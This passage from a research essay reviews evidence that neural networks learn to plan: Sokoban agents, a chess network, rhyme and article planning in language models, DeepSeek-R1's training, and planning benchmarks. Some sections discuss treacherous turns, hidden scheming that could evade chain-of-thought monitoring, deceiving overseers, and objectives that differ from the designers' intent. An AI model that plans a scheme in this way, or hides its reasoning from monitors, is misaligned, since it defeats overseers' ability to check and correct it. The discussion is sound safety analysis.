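To build the paths, the network uses small grids of weights called kernels, which it applies in the same way at every square. The process runs roughly as follows:

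1. Some kernels detect boxes, targets and the agent, and start a short piece of path next to them.
2. Others extend each piece by one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They favour going straight on and turn mainly when the way is blocked.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same kernels carry these back along the path, which erases the last few steps and lets another route develop.
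4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The kernels that extend a path encode where a box ends up when the agent pushes it, which is part of a world model. Nobody wrote this into the code, and the training method did not require it.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the explanation by altering the network. When they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the number of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. When they cut the connections through which two directions suppress each other, both paths stayed active. Editing the path channels directly changed the agent's actions more reliably than editing through the earlier probes. They concluded that the probes had partly relied on channels that only correlate with the plan. They found the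 same kinds of kernel in four other networks they had trained separately.

The DRC, a type of LSTM, learned a planning procedure that suits its own operations. It extends every path at once, which takes the same computation however many paths there are, rather than keeping a list of branches or simulating one line of play after another. Byrnes had argued that an LSTM would be orders of magnitude too slow at tree search, which may be true, but the DRC learned to plan without tree search.

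These studies also tested whether a learned routine still works on problems longer than those in training. The network had trained on ten-by-ten boards, and its output stage accepted only that size. The FAR.AI researchers replaced that stage and tried the network on puzzles made by other people. It solved 45 per cent of those that fitted the original size and 13 per cent of those that were larger in both directions. In simple zigzag corridors, it succeeded on boards up to 15 squares wide and failed on wider ones, however long it had to compute. Taufeeque and colleagues later made the path-extending kernels 1.4 times stronger, and the network then solved a 40-by-40 level. The routine was general enough for much longer paths, but training had tuned it only for the lengths needed on the training boards.

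Taufeeque and colleagues also claimed that their network settles whether learned optimisers that act as agents exist. The numbers in the path channels work somewhat like the internal objective that Hubinger and colleagues required, since targets raise them and obstacles lower them. But each step reduces the training reward, and the channels don't record the length of a path. The agent usually takes the shorter path only because the two ends of that path meet sooner, and the researchers could use this to make it take the longer one. The network can fairly be called a learned optimiser in a loose sense, and its objective already differs slightly, though harmlessly, from the one its designers specified.

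### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela normally combines a neural network with tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues removed the search and asked whether the network looks ahead on its own. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it chooses a move in a single pass. It is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and it processes each of the 64 squares much as they process a word.

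Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, because simple rules of thumb were less likely to be enough to solve them. In one example, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 and delivers checkmate. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows. The researchers counted each player's turn separately, so the rook move is the third move.

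Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board where the solution no longer worked. They copied the activations for one square, at one layer, from the altered run into the original and measured how much less likely the right first move became. If the network had looked ahead to the rook move, replacing the activations for h4 should make the right first move less likely, even though White had not yet played anything.

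In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to take a probability of 50 per cent down to 13 per cent. This effect was more than three times the average for the most important of the unrelated squares. The researchers also identified an attention head, a component that passes information between squares, that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, blocking this one link reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to take a probability of 50 per cent down to 18 per cent or less. A probe predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained network.

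Jenner and colleagues acknowledged limits to this result. They had chosen unusually difficult puzzles, so they could not say how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play. They also studied only the best line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found 609 puzzles with two good lines between which the network was almost evenly divided. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as would be expected if it judged a first move partly by what it leads to. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though a probe could recover the seventh only poorly. The mechanisms varied with the type of position, and some responded mainly to checkmates. He could not determine whether the network was truly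 planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

Garfinkel doubted that a single pass through a network has enough sequential steps for planning. The chess results suggest that 15 layers are enough to look a few moves ahead, but his point about depth still applies. The network's look-ahead fades by about the seventh move, and unlike the DRC, it cannot run for more steps on a hard position.

### Solutions that never reach the board

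A network can also work out a good plan and then do something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move, but later layers replaced it with another. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", nearly half of which led to a forced checkmate.

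The researchers repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on the forgotten puzzles and found that the look-ahead was still there. The square of the third move still mattered, and a probe could still predict that move with up to 79 per cent accuracy. Most of the correct moves involved a sacrifice, but the network usually chose a quiet, safe move. The researchers suspected that habits of safe play, sensible in most games, were overriding the solution. When they adjusted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

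Leela's network probably failed on the forgotten puzzles because it applied a habit from ordinary positions to rare ones, not because its training objective was wrong. When Sandmann and colleagues ran those puzzles through the search that had produced Leela's training data, the search put an average of 93.1 per cent of its effort into the right move. If such positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution.

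Learned caution might suppress a treacherous turn, because it would be a rare and drastic action, even if the agent had worked out that it would succeed. But the network had the ability even though its moves did not show it, and a small adjustment brought it out, so someone who judged the network only by its moves would have underestimated it.

### Whether less specialised networks learn to plan

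The Sokoban and chess networks both had help learning to plan. The DRC's board-shaped memory suits Sokoban, where a push affects only neighbouring squares. This gives the network a strong inductive bias towards planning by extending a path one square at a time. Leela's network has a more general architecture, but it learned by imitating the results of a tree search, and its input includes which squares a piece could reach from each square. Neither case shows a general-purpose network learning to plan from reward alone.

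Bush and colleagues tested some variations and found evidence of planning in DRC agents without the extra ticks, in a DRC agent that played a small version of Pac-Man, and in a ResNet that played Sokoban. The FAR.AI researchers also found a plan that influenced behaviour in a ResNet, but their other main results did not hold for it. A ResNet has no memory, so it couldn't benefit from walking in circles. A ResNet is also still a convolutional network that processes the board as a grid. Bush and colleagues wrote that it remains unanswered whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

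*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) moved further from board puzzles. It examined model-free agents with a few hundred memory units that had to find food in ForageWorld, a large simulated environment. The agents returned to places where they had found food, explored where they were uncertain, and kept track of their position in the environment. The researchers described this as planning-like behaviour, of a kind that people usually associate with agents that have a world model. The result suggests that useful internal maps don't require a memory shaped like the board. But an agent can remember where food is and go back there without comparing possible futures, so this is weaker evidence of planning than the edited plans in Sokoban.

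*From Memories to Maps* (2025) bears more directly on Sharkey's argument. The researchers trained a transformer on many tasks so that it would learn new ones while acting, the situation in which he expected planning to emerge. They then looked inside it to see which stored memories influenced its decisions in a simple grid world. It learned quickly in new tasks, but they found no signs of model-based planning or standard model-free learning. Earlier researchers had inferred from behaviour that agents trained this way do plan. The 2025 team accepts that such agents might learn to plan in other settings, but this one had found a strategy that fits neither category.

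## Planning inside a language model before it writes

Language models come closer to a general test of learned planning than the Sokoban and chess networks do. Their architecture isn't designed for a particular game, and in the first and largest stage of training they only learn to predict the next token of human-written text. Researchers call planning "latent" when it happens in a model's activations and doesn't appear in its text.

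### Why predicting one token can reward preparing others

Sometimes the next token depends on a later one. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the writer chose "an" because "accountant" follows it. A model that has already computed that "accountant" is likely to follow will predict "an" more reliably than one that hasn't.

Training can also reward preparation that does nothing for the next token. At each position in a text, a transformer can read the activations it computed at earlier positions. The computation at position i therefore affects the prediction error at that position, ℓᵢ, and also the errors at later positions. Training adjusts that computation to reduce the sum of them all:

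ℓᵢ + ℓᵢ₊₁ + … + ℓₙ

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested how much models use this opportunity. They distinguished "pre-caching", where a model computes something at one position because it will be useful later, from "breadcrumbs", where the computation that helps with the next token also happens to help with later ones. To separate the two, they trained some models "myopically". Later positions could still read earlier activations, but training adjusted the computation at each position only to reduce the error at that position. Any advantage of ordinary training over myopic training measures the value of pre-caching.

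The first experiment used an artificial task that calls for preparation. The model receives a series of random numbers and must sometimes output the sum of a sine function applied to each of the previous ten. The easy method is to compute each sine when its number arrives and add them up later. An ordinary two-layer transformer learned to do this, even when it had to output the sum only 1 per cent of the time. At 30 per cent, its error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for a myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

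Pre-caching mattered much less in ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million weights, with both ordinary and myopic training. The average error was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the myopic model gave the correct token about 11 per cent less probability. A version that could not use earlier positions at all had an error of 5.33. Myopic training therefore kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of earlier text, which means most of the useful information was a by-product of predicting the next token.

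The difference grew with model size in the Pythia family, which Wu and colleagues tested up to 2.8 billion weights. They had too little data to train the larger models from scratch, so they started from versions that had already been trained in the ordinary way. This makes the trend harder to interpret, because even the "myopic" models began with whatever preparation they had learned in that earlier training.

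Factors other than size also matter. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained tiny models on simple children's stories and found a difference of 0.76, about six times the figure for GPT-2. The models learned basic grammar equally well without pre-caching. The paper also describes a third way that information about later tokens can arise. A model applies the same weights at every position, so a computation it learns for some positions may also appear at others where it isn't useful.

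They then examined Gemma 2, a Google model with two billion weights. A simple predictor can use the model's activations to guess tokens up to five places ahead. They found that it relied less on activations that mainly affect later tokens than on those that mainly affect the next one. Rofin and colleagues called this strong evidence for breadcrumbs over planning. But they measured it across general text, where a writer seldom has to prepare for a particular word, so the result doesn't settle whether the model plans rhymes.

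### A predictable word and a planned word

Probes can often decode a later word from a model's activations, but this is weak evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave the example of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, although the task requires no planning. They proposed two stricter conditions, both of which a model must meet:

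- **Forward planning:** the model has an internal representation of a later word or idea, and this representation causes the model to write it.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for the later one.

A model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may meet only the first condition. If it already represents "Austin" when it reads "Texas", removing that representation could stop it from writing "Austin". But it would write "is" whichever city came next, so the representation probably didn't influence that word.

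Unlike the conditions Bush and colleagues applied to the Sokoban agent, Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions don't require a model to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences. A model could meet both by settling on the first word that comes up and writing towards it, without comparing it with any other.

### Planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence of backward planning comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

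The researchers expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. To check, they used a transcoder, a second network that imitates part of the model's computation. It does this with units called features, which often correspond to a recognisable concept. Few features are active at a time, and researchers label each one by looking at the texts that activate it most. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The "rabbit" features promoted a group of features for comparisons, which helped to produce the word "like".

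The transcoder is only an approximation, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the explanation by changing activations in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to write a different line ending in the other candidate, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed both candidates and injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem. This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break.

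They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line no longer rhymes, but it introduces a meadow that makes the last word fit. This is good evidence that the planned word shaped the words before it.

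Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. They also said their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they had selected successful cases for the paper. Their results show that this model can plan a line of verse, but not how often it does.

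### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen, one of the rhyme study's researchers, looked for the same ability in models that anyone can download. They chose five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. Comparing models from one family makes it easier to see the effect of size.

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest task used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model had to choose "a" or "an" before naming the profession or object. Since "a" was correct for 353 of the descriptions, a model that always chose it would be right 77 per cent of the time. They therefore measured recall separately for each article, meaning how often the model predicted that article when it was correct.

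All five models had a recall above 0.8 for "a", but only the largest did for "an". The two smallest always chose "a", and the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models fell in between. In another task, the models had to complete sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Some of the smaller models could calculate the answer but failed to use it to choose the verb before it, so they wrote "there are 1 dog".

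The researchers used transcoders to look for features that represented the planned word before the model had written the article. They found such features for "accountant", which activated other features that promoted "an". They then changed the strength of these planning features:

| Change to the planning features | Cases requiring "an" | Cases requiring "a" |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off, where the model had been right | "An" became less likely | Almost no effect |
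| Raised to five times their usual strength, where the model had been wrong | "An" became much more likely | Almost no effect |

The difference makes sense if "a" is the default and a model needs a plan mainly to choose "an". Strengthening the planning features also improved performance in the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, which suggests that they had the beginnings of the same mechanism. Strengthening random features did not improve performance. When these models wrongly chose "a", far fewer planning features were active than when they correctly chose "an".

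The planning features seem to work largely through intermediate features that select the article. A simpler explanation would be that the "accountant" features promote "an" directly, because the two words so often occur together. But when Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the planning features again while holding the model's other features fixed, the effect was much weaker, and the change did harm as often as good. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, which would require no planning. Hanna and Ameisen thought this unlikely for a phrase such as "is 1", where similar planning features appeared.

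This is about the shortest plan possible, since the planned word comes immediately after the word it influences. The planning also seems to depend on the task, since Hanna and Ameisen's experiments were less successful on a Spanish version, where the model had to choose between "el" and "la". They concluded that models acquire planning piece by piece, starting with cases common in the training data, and do not learn one general procedure.

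### Rhymes that models look up late

To test longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen models 985 first lines of couplets on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60 per cent with a full rhyme, or about 80 per cent if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. But when the researchers traced how the larger models rhymed, they found something closer to the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Claude. A model began the second line with little planning. Features that detect the approaching end of a line later directed its attention back to the last word of the first line. The model then retrieved that word's sound and chose a word that matched it.

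The models met the condition for forward planning. At the end of the first line, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme and added those for another, and the larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. The words in between often changed too, so the researchers checked whether they led up to the new rhyme. They removed the last word from the original line and the altered one, and had the model complete each while still pushing it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often with either line, so the altered words didn't prepare for it any better than the original ones.

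The models showed some signs of planning over shorter distances. In a small minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had active features for a word such as "night" before it wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen activated features of this kind in ordinary stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that suited the word. But few outputs made sense, contained the word and prepared for it.

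Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *What's the Plan?*, after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's activations over lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another, and added the difference at a single token near the end of the first line of a couplet. In one example, this changed the second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In another test, they hid the first line and removed the last word from second lines that the models had written normally. Every model filled in a word with the right rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line contained some preparation for its ending.

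The two studies are compatible because they set different standards. Maar and colleagues counted any preparation above chance as planning, while Hanna and Ameisen asked whether a changed plan led to better preparation for the new rhyme. A changed rhyme also does not by itself show a changed plan. Maar and colleagues could reliably change the rhyme by editing the last word of the first line, but a model that uses this word only when choosing the rhyme would respond the same way without any planning.

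*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared two positions in rhyming verse, the last word of the first line and the line break after it, in 14 models from the Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models in all three families. In ordinary text, similar probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on word frequency.

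They then tested whether the models used this information. For example, they ran a model on a line ending in "fear" and copied its activations at one position into a run on the same line ending in "fright" instead. The table shows how often the second line then rhymed with the substituted word.

| Model | Activations replaced at the last word | Activations replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
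| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. About halfway through its layers, five attention heads copied the rhyme from the last word to the line break, and the model then relied on that copy. All the other models kept using the last word itself, which agrees with what Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen. In these other models, the information that the probes decoded at the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme.

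Each figure in the table comes from five pairs of lines, with 20 completions per pair. Ma and Rui found the same pattern with a second method and more data. Their main measure was the final rhyme, so they showed forward planning in Gemma-3-27B but did not establish that the stored rhyme shapes the rest of the line. Llama-3.1-70B has more than twice as many weights as Gemma but did not use the line break, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model stores a plan at the line break.

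### From a rhyme to a hidden scheme

These experiments count against the strict view that planning must be engineered. Nobody wrote a procedure into Claude or Qwen for choosing a later word and preparing for it, yet both sometimes do this. The clearest evidence that this ability grows with scale comes from one model family, Qwen-3, and mostly concerns plans that span a few words. The experiments cover models with up to 70 billion weights and a commercial model from 2024, so they don't show how far ahead the strongest models of 2026 plan.

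A hidden scheme lasting days would be very different from a planned rhyme. The planned rhymes in Ma and Rui's experiment appeared about eight tokens after the line break, whereas an agent working for days may write many thousands of tokens. A plan for a rhyme is also just one word or sound, which the model can drop after finishing the line. None of these experiments tested the other abilities a treacherous turn requires, such as predicting how overseers will react.

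The architecture also limits how much a model can work out without writing anything. Information moves only upwards through the layers, both within a position and from one position to later ones. An unbroken chain of hidden computation therefore can't have more stages than the model has layers (80 in Llama-3.1-70B), however long the text is. To continue the chain, the model has to write a token and read it back. This is Garfinkel's point about sequential steps, and it suggests that a long and complicated scheme would have to pass partly through the model's text.

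Hanna and Ameisen still connect latent planning to scheming, because researchers have caught models scheming in tests by reading their written reasoning. Planning that stays in the activations would escape this check. Even hiding part of a scheme this way could cause trouble, since a model might settle on a conclusion internally and then write reasoning that leads to it. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which models nudged towards a wrong answer wrote explanations to justify it, and they interpret this as a form of latent planning.

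Wu and colleagues suggested that myopic training might make models safer or easier to understand, since each computation would serve only the next token. But it would not remove all latent planning, because computing that "accountant" is likely to follow would still help a myopic model predict "an". The performance gap between ordinary and myopic models grows with size, so myopic training would probably reduce performance more in larger models.

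Hanna and Ameisen also expect some kinds of training to encourage planning more than others. When a model learns from existing text, it sees the correct previous word at every step, even if it would have chosen a different one. If it fails to predict "an", the text still supplies the word, so the model's failure to plan ahead doesn't stop it from predicting "accountant" next. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistakes, which may encourage more planning. They recommend monitoring latent planning as models grow, but their method requires transcoders, which are scarce for large open models.

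## Planning that language models learn to write out

A language model that writes down its intermediate results can plan for much longer than its layers alone would allow. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and reinforcement learning has made models much better at using it.

### How writing adds sequential steps

Suppose a model has 100 layers, which allow about 100 sequential steps for each token. Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, so the next 100 steps can build on the result. After 10,000 tokens, the chain can be up to a million steps long (100 × 10,000). At 100 steps a second, the human rate suggested in Garfinkel's discussion with Carlsmith, a person would take nearly three hours to complete that many.

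The million is an upper limit. If the model chooses each token from 100,000 possibilities, a token carries only about 17 bits, a small part of what the layers computed. And some long calculations need few sequential steps. A model could add a thousand numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. Extra steps matter most when each result determines what to work out next, as when a planner must know where one action leads before considering the following one.

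In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek compared its reasoning model R1 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which usually answers without a long chain of thought, and the results fit this account. R1 solved 61.8 per cent of problems from 2024 mathematics contests and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. It used fewer than 7,000 on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7 per cent with an average of 711 tokens. When DeepSeek gave GPT-4o 16 attempts at each problem and took the most common answer, it used more tokens than R1 but hardly improved. Each attempt started afresh, so the extra tokens did not make the chain longer. However, the two models were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sequential steps.

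### The training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained an earlier version, R1-Zero, without showing it any examples of how to reason. The starting point was DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had only learned to predict text. DeepSeek trained this model by reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, coding and logic, using a prompt template with instructions to write out the reasoning first, then the answer, and to mark off the two parts. The model received one reward for a correct answer, which software could check, and an equally weighted one for following the format, but none for the content of its reasoning.

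The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes 16 responses to the same question.
2. Software gives each response a reward, r.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group by calculating A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the weights to make responses with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely, with limits on how far the model can change.

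Suppose four of the 16 responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0 (leaving aside the format reward). Each correct response has an A of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so this kind of training works only if the base model succeeds occasionally. The algorithm gives the whole response a single value of A, which doesn't show which sentences helped. A habit such as checking a result can spread because responses that contain it succeed more often.

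DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, on about 5.3 million responses. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, its success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its responses grew much longer, and words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as common. The word "wait" almost never appeared early in training but became frequent after step 8,000. In one published response, the model stops partway through an equation and goes back over its work step by step.

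Counts of words such as "wait" are weak evidence of better reasoning, because longer responses have room for more of them and a model can write "wait" without checking anything. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, when both length and accuracy jumped, so the higher limit may explain some of the late change. But the overall rise in accuracy shows that the model learned to use longer responses well. When it tries a method, finds that it isn't working and switches to another, it meets a version of the three conditions that Bush and colleagues set for planning, although its actions are steps in an argument.

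The result depended heavily on the base model. When DeepSeek used the same approach on smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion weights, their responses became longer but repetitive, and their AIME results didn't improve meaningfully. DeepSeek-V3-Base had also seen a lot of reasoning in its training text, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. To check whether such answers were essential, DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. It reached 22.3 per cent on the AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for the standard instruction-following version. Text from earlier reasoning models was therefore unnecessary, but Qwen2-Math had still learned from mathematical text.

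DeepSeek also tried to build a planner into the system, using Monte Carlo tree search in the style of AlphaGo. The model divided its answers into smaller parts so the search could explore different ways to continue from each one. A second model estimated how promising each partial answer was. DeepSeek planned to train both models on the answers the search found and then repeat the process, as AlphaGo Zero does with its games.

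The researchers abandoned tree search for two reasons. A chess player typically has a few dozen legal moves, while a language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens at each step, so the number of possible continuations grows far faster. The researchers capped how far the search could branch, but it could then get stuck on mediocre answers. They also found it hard to train a model to score unfinished reasoning, and inaccurate scores misdirect the whole search. They noted that tree search can still improve answers when a good scoring model already exists, and that their failure doesn't prove the method can't work. Still, these developers tried both approaches and dropped the hand-written search, as one would expect for open-ended problems from Sharkey's reading of the Bitter Lesson.

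### Whether the training adds new abilities

R1-Zero may have learned new ways to reason, or it may have learned to do reliably what its base model could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these possibilities by giving other models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is:

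1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 2 per cent of attempts. With 256 attempts at each, it has a 99.4 per cent chance of solving either one. Reinforcement learning then raises its success rate to 60 per cent on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. The trained model's average success rate on a single attempt is 30 per cent, up from 2 per cent, but it will never solve the second problem.

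Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual problems, with models of up to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while success over 256 attempts fell.

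Lucky guesses don't explain the base models' results. The researchers read a base model's correct responses to 25 problems it rarely solved, and for 24 of the problems they found at least one response with valid reasoning. Base models also assigned high probability to the responses of the models trained from them.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, asked whether better sampling could replace the training altogether. A language model normally chooses one token at a time. Karan and Du instead favoured whole responses that the model considers likely, by raising the probability p of each complete response to a power α:

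p(response)ᵅ

This example, adapted from theirs, shows the difference. Suppose a response can begin with token A, which leads to one full response with a probability of 40 per cent, or with token B, which leads to three with a probability of 20 per cent each. B is the more likely first token, at 60 per cent. But when α is 2, A has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B has a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so the method favours A. It favours a first token that leads to one very likely response over one that leads to several less likely responses.

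Nobody can calculate these weights for every possible response, so a program approximates them. It has the model write a draft, then rewrite everything after a random point. The program compares the two versions, usually keeps the one with the higher weight, and repeats. With three small models, this nearly matched GRPO on the kind of mathematics used in training and beat it on some other tasks, including coding. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a follow-up with the same main title, reports better results when the program rewrites from points where the model is uncertain about the next token, since these are more likely to be real decision points.

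The base models evidently had more reasoning ability than ordinary sampling brought out. But Karan and Du's program is a human-written search procedure that generates alternatives and selects among them. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) describes its result as a "global planning effect". A model trained by reinforcement learning reaches similar scores in a single response without such a program, so the training can apparently replace a hand-written search, even if it adds no new knowledge.

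In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted the sentences in trained models' reasoning into between 5 and 15 types, such as checking a result, backtracking and setting a subgoal. For each type, they found an adjustment to the base model's activations that made it behave in that way. They then let the base model write, and used the trained model only to decide which adjustment to apply and when.

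For four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, this combination closed about 76 per cent of the gap in mathematics scores between the base and trained versions, although the researchers adjusted only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. They concluded that the base models could already perform the operations and that training mainly taught them when to use them.

For models that had learned by imitating R1's written reasoning, the same method recovered only 11 per cent. Yue and colleagues likewise found that distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger one, let a model solve problems its base version could not. Imitating R1 therefore gave these smaller models something they lacked, but these results don't show whether R1 got it from reinforcement learning or from its much larger base model. Running the same tests on R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3-Base would help to settle this.

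### How far Byrnes can rely on this evidence

In a footnote to *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes cites these three papers to support his claim that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitating human text. The papers support this claim fairly well for small models trained on mathematics and coding. They are less useful for judging how dangerous a model's planning could become, because a long scheme depends on reliability.

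Suppose a task has ten steps. A base model that gets each step right 30 per cent of the time will complete all ten in about one attempt in 170,000. If training raises the rate to 90 per cent, the model will succeed in about 35 per cent of attempts. The base model could sometimes do each step, but in practice only the trained model can complete the task. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually form a correct answer given an astronomical number of attempts, so they considered only numbers of attempts that are feasible today. If ability is judged within that limit, training could add new abilities on long tasks even if it added none on short ones.

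Repeated attempts also help only if there is a way to identify the successful one. A mathematics benchmark has an answer key, but an agent attempting a treacherous turn can't try 256 versions and keep the one that worked. Its success depends on the quality of its first attempt, which is where reinforcement learning helped most.

The papers are even weaker evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Their experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights and mostly tested problems that a model answers in a single response. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would let a model overtake its base version. They also suggested that what was missing might be practice in which a model acts, sees the result and acts again. Developers now train agents this way. Outside researchers can't repeat the comparison on the leading commercial models because the companies don't release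 the base versions. Byrnes may still be right about these models, but the 2025 papers can't establish it.

Byrnes's argument about ruthlessness also faces a difficulty. If reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use operations it learned from people, the operations come from imitation, but results determine how the model combines them. The search that Byrnes calls consequentialism can work with familiar human methods. For example, a plan to deceive an overseer might consist entirely of steps that people have described in writing.

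### Planning benchmarks

Automated planning offers a more direct test than mathematics. A researcher writes a formal description of the starting situation, the goal, and the possible actions, including when each action is allowed and what it changes. A solver must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. If a package is on a truck in Paris and has to reach London, the plan might be to drive the truck to London and unload the package. Software can check exactly whether a plan of any length reaches the goal.

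Early language models did very badly on these tasks. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues documented the failures in several studies and built a test called PlanBench. In its Blocksworld tasks, a model must plan how to restack up to five blocks into a given arrangement, which takes at most 16 steps. Language models couldn't solve even these reliably. When researchers replaced the meaningful names with arbitrary ones, which leaves the logic unchanged, the models almost never succeeded. The natural explanation was that they were recalling familiar patterns from their training text.

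Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a system in which a language model suggests plans and separate software checks them, returning any errors to the model until a plan passes. People write the checking software, so the system has at least half of a built-in planner.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested whether newer models still needed this help. They generated 360 new tasks across eight types of problem, some with hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The language models had no tools, so they couldn't call a planning program, and checking software scored only their final plans. The researchers compared them with classical planners, search programs written by experts, which had 30 minutes each per task. They also made a second version of every task that replaced all the names with random strings. The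 table shows the number of tasks solved and includes a Google model released in 2026.

| Solver | Ordinary names | Obscured names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a standard classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |

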